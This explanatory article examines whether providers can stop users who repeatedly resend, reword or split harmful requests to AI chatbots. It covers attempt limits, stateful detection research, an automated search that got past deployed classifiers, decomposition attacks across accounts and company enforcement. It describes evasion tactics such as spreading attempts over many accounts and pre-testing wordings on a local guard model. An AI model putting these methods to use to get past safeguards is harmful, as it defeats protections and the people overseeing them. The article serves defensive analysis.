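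A filter can also check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for these output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But the theorem concerns answers whose harm no efficient program can recognise. The researchers point out that an output filter is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise. Instructions for making a weapon usually are. The researchers' example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client.

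## Does tracking repeated attempts work better than judging each one?

If a filter checks only the current request, the thirtieth copy of a request from the same person has the same chance of passing as the first. *Cross-request monitoring* means judging a user's or an account's requests together. A provider can apply an earlier verdict to similar requests, limit the number of attempts, link conversations that seem to come from one person, search its traffic in bulk for suspicious patterns, or warn and ban accounts. All of these need some record of past behaviour, and most need a way to tell who sent each request.

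### What a limit buys

Suppose a harmful request has a pass probability of 2%. Someone who can resend it without limit will almost certainly get an answer eventually. If the provider stops them after five attempts, their chance of success is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

The filter is no more accurate than before, but persistence gains much less.

Anyone who can open more accounts gets five more attempts with each. Ten accounts bring the chance of success back up to 64%, and getting an answer takes about ten accounts on average. How well the limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account. For the user in the earlier example, who would save 20 minutes and spends ten seconds on a resend, five more attempts save an average of 115 seconds and take an average of 48, since the user stops after succeeding. Opening another account is worthwhile only if it takes less than the 67-second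 difference. A provider can easily make it take longer by asking for a phone number or a payment card, though this won't deter someone who values the answer at thousands of dollars.

The limit also affects honest users. If a filter wrongly blocks a harmless request on 80% of runs, the request has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. About a third of users making such requests would therefore never get an answer, though they would have got one with more attempts.

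### A search without bans

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI companies' safeguards, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The search's only feedback was whether the filter blocked each request. It took about 660,000 queries costing roughly $330 for Anthropic and 800,000 costing roughly $210 for OpenAI, on accounts exempt from bans. AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not stop such searches and recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Both companies saw the results before publication, developed countermeasures against this particular search, and are continuing to test their defences with AISI.

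The exemption from bans matters a great deal because AISI expects repeated flags on a standard account to lead to a ban, and it counts such bans among the kinds of monitoring it recommends. Suppose the filter had flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the provider had banned each account at its fiftieth flag. The search would have used up 6,600 accounts, and the $330 in query fees would have been a minor expense. The method also takes expertise. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.

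### Detecting the search

The idea of watching for a sequence of attempts comes from work on image classifiers. To fool a classifier with barely visible changes to a picture, an attacker usually has to send it many nearly identical pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing each user's recent pictures and measuring how close every new one is to its k nearest neighbours among them:

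average distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) ÷ k

If the average falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag only 0.1% of a stream of ordinary pictures. They suggested sometimes delaying the ban by a random number of queries, so that the attacker couldn't tell which query had triggered it. They measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would have to open, assuming each one costs something.

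An attacker with enough accounts could still succeed. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each picture with those submitted by all users. It gives each picture a fingerprint of many short hashes, most of which similar pictures share. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, although the attacks typically needed thousands. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded, while 78% to 100% succeeded against the earlier system.

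These results didn't hold up against attackers who adapted. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on four such systems, including these two, that used rejections to learn what each system counted as similar. This raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several sets of pictures.

A stricter detector would also flag more innocent sequences. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which look alike for an innocent reason. It also describes a detector that ignores similarity and flags accounts that send many inputs close to the classifier's boundary. For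 a content filter, these would be accounts whose requests keep scoring just above or below the threshold. But by the time an account shows this pattern, the person is probably close to succeeding, and they can hide the pattern by spreading the attempts over several accounts.

Resent text prompts are easier to track than the images in these attacks because they are exact copies, which any shared record can recognise. Reworded prompts are harder to track because they can keep their aim while changing nearly every word, whereas the images have to stay almost the same.

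### Letting an earlier verdict stand

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for text. The system keeps one record of all traffic and uses no account information. It converts each request into two lists of numbers, one for its literal meaning and one for its apparent aim. If the literal meaning is close enough to that of an earlier request, the new request gets the same verdict with no further analysis. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the new request if its apparent aim is too close to that of any earlier request. Training places the parts of each harmful task close together and harmless requests farther away, so a series of ordinary requests on one subject should not trigger a block.

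The system is meant to catch people who split a harmful task into requests that look harmless separately. On tasks it had not seen in training, it blocked at least one request in 77% of harmful tasks while blocking under 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came, on average, at position 2.65 in the sequence, so one or two requests had usually been answered already. Requiring two similar earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, reduced the 77% to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%.

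Sun and colleagues let earlier verdicts stand to reduce false alarms on repeated harmless requests. The same rule would make resending a request useless, because every copy would get the first verdict, even if chance had affected it. The rule also covers lightly reworded requests, which making the filter deterministic would not do by itself.

Matching new requests against a shared record of earlier decisions turns the first decision into a precedent, even when it was wrong. Results become more repeatable but less predictable from the published rules, since a user's request can fail because of what a stranger sent last week. The similarity threshold also has to be high, because changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous, but a high threshold misses heavier rewordings.

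### Tracking people instead of texts

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user's history helps to identify people who split up harmful tasks. It measured this with the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama-3-70B, an open model, had an AUC of 0.71 when it judged requests without the user's history, and 0.86 when it saw up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of 10 to 400. A smaller guard model, which the researchers had already trained on such requests, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

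Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because harmless filler can push older requests out of a fixed window. Filler still raised the rate of false alarms considerably for every classifier tested. Because harmless users vastly outnumber harmful ones, the system could still flag mostly innocent people even with an AUC of 0.86.

Brown and colleagues assumed that the provider can trace all of a person's requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Three new accounts might each ask for a different piece of a harmful program, and each piece might also have ordinary uses. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will put the pieces together elsewhere. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so the provider cannot tell which is true by analyzing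 the requests.

Sun and colleagues worked out the best that any monitor could do if neither the text nor the account distinguishes an attacker's requests from harmless requests for the same piece. Let β be the share of harmless requests the provider blocks, R the number of attempts allowed for each piece, and d the share of harmless requests it would have to block to stop the attack completely when R is 1. Then

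lowest possible attack success = 1 − β ÷ (d × [R − (R − 1)β])

or zero if this is negative. If d is 25% and the provider blocks 10% of harmless requests, attacks succeed at least 60% of the time with one attempt per piece and at least 91% with five. To stop a persistent attacker, the provider has to block every retry, which means also blocking the retries of harmless users who want the same thing. The effect depends partly on how one counts, though. If the provider counts each harmless user once, and only when all of that user's attempts fail, the number of attempts drops out of the formula.

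Treating new accounts more strictly helps a provider if harmless requests come from familiar accounts and attacks from new ones. Sun and colleagues found that this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from each decision. They tested ten policies, including TwinGate, on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. None of the policies reliably stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded with one attempt per piece of code, and all succeeded with two.

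This is the hardest case for monitoring because the provider should normally allow each piece. Resending a refused request leaves much clearer evidence. Tracking therefore works best against resends, which a deterministic filter can also stop, and less well against people who change what they ask or divide it among accounts. For those cases, Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable identification, a cost for new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

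### What providers do

For individual users, OpenAI typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a block and reserves bans for "egregious behavior". According to OpenAI's guidance on account warnings, attempts to bypass safeguards can also bring a warning, and continued violations can lead to permanent closure. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists repeat violations among the factors that affect the company's response. OpenAI is stricter about some violations, such as requests for child sexual abuse material. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT ends the conversation after such a request and OpenAI may suspend the account, with longer suspensions or permanent closure for repeated violations.

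OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations, because a message can seem harmless on its own (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). Trained staff review flagged activity together with the user's earlier behaviour. After a ban, OpenAI may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations and warns developers based on thresholds for the whole account. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for its OpenAI service takes into account how often harmful content appears in a customer's requests and how severe it is. *Abuse Monitoring*, part of the manual for Microsoft's healthcare chatbot service, describes the closest thing to an explicit limit on attempts. If a person sends several problematic prompts within a short period, the service blocks them until an administrator lifts the block.

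Ending a conversation, by contrast, hardly limits attempts. Anthropic lets Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users, but they can usually start a new chat or edit an earlier message and retry, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* (2026). In the story logs, resends also worked better in new conversations, so a record that covers only one conversation would miss most of the problem.

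Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its guidance on bans how many violations lead to a ban. Publishing the number would make enforcement more predictable, but people would also learn how many attempts they could make without being banned.

The companies' figures show extensive enforcement but don't measure how well it works. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. That total doesn't separate repeated attempts from other grounds, such as opening an account in an unsupported country. Mint's *OpenAI says Chinese agents used ChatGPT to plan mass surveillance tools* (2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and October 2025. The News International's *‘From dating scams to fake lawyers’* (2026) reports that OpenAI described further bans in February 2026, including a cluster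 of accounts behind a dating scam. Such reports show that OpenAI can sometimes link accounts, but they can't include the accounts it missed.

One such miss became public that month, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer from ChatGPT but learned of a second account only after police released the killer's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI acknowledged that its system for finding returning violators had missed the account and promised to improve the system.

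OpenAI has since made extra accounts harder to get. In early November 2026, it began limiting how many accounts on three paid plans can share a device or payment card, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号*, 2026).

### The cost to everyone else

A record of refusals also includes the filter's mistakes. Suppose a provider warns anyone who has five requests blocked in a month, and a person sends 1,000 harmless requests in that time. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, this person will have five blocked on average and a 56% chance of a warning. If it wrongly blocks 0.05%, the chance falls to about one in 5,800. Tracking therefore works much better when the filter is accurate.

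Mistakes tend to hit the same people repeatedly, but the calculation assumes they fall at random. A security researcher or a chemist may trigger a filter every day, which a monitor could easily flag as persistence. 机器之心 describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

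Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The share of bans that were mistaken could be much higher, since most banned users didn't appeal.

In the story logs, people also repeated prompts that the model had not refused, so a monitor that only counts repeats would flag many users who just want another version. Someone who follows OpenAI's advice to narrow a blocked request and try again may also look much like someone trying to bypass a safeguard, which can lead to a warning.

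To link requests, providers also have to keep information about people. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and their system kept a compressed representation of each picture instead of the picture itself. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable identifier to each end user's requests, and to hash email addresses or usernames first. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one person without cutting off the developer's whole organisation. But finding someone's other accounts takes more revealing data, such as payment card and device details.

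Privacy protections can also weaken the monitoring. Under a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, the company's reviewers could see only flagged prompts, and customers with highly confidential data could apply for an exemption from abuse monitoring. Short retention has a similar effect. Blacklight clears its record every day or two, so someone who waits that long can try again without their earlier attempts being counted.

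Tracking repeated attempts doesn't work on models that people download and run themselves. Chen and colleagues noted that their defence isn't feasible when the attacker has the model, because nobody else sees the attempts. The same problem can affect a hosted chatbot if its filter is a publicly available guard model, since people can test wordings on their own copy and send the provider only one that passes. Keeping the filter private makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, because a wording that gets past one model may also get past another.
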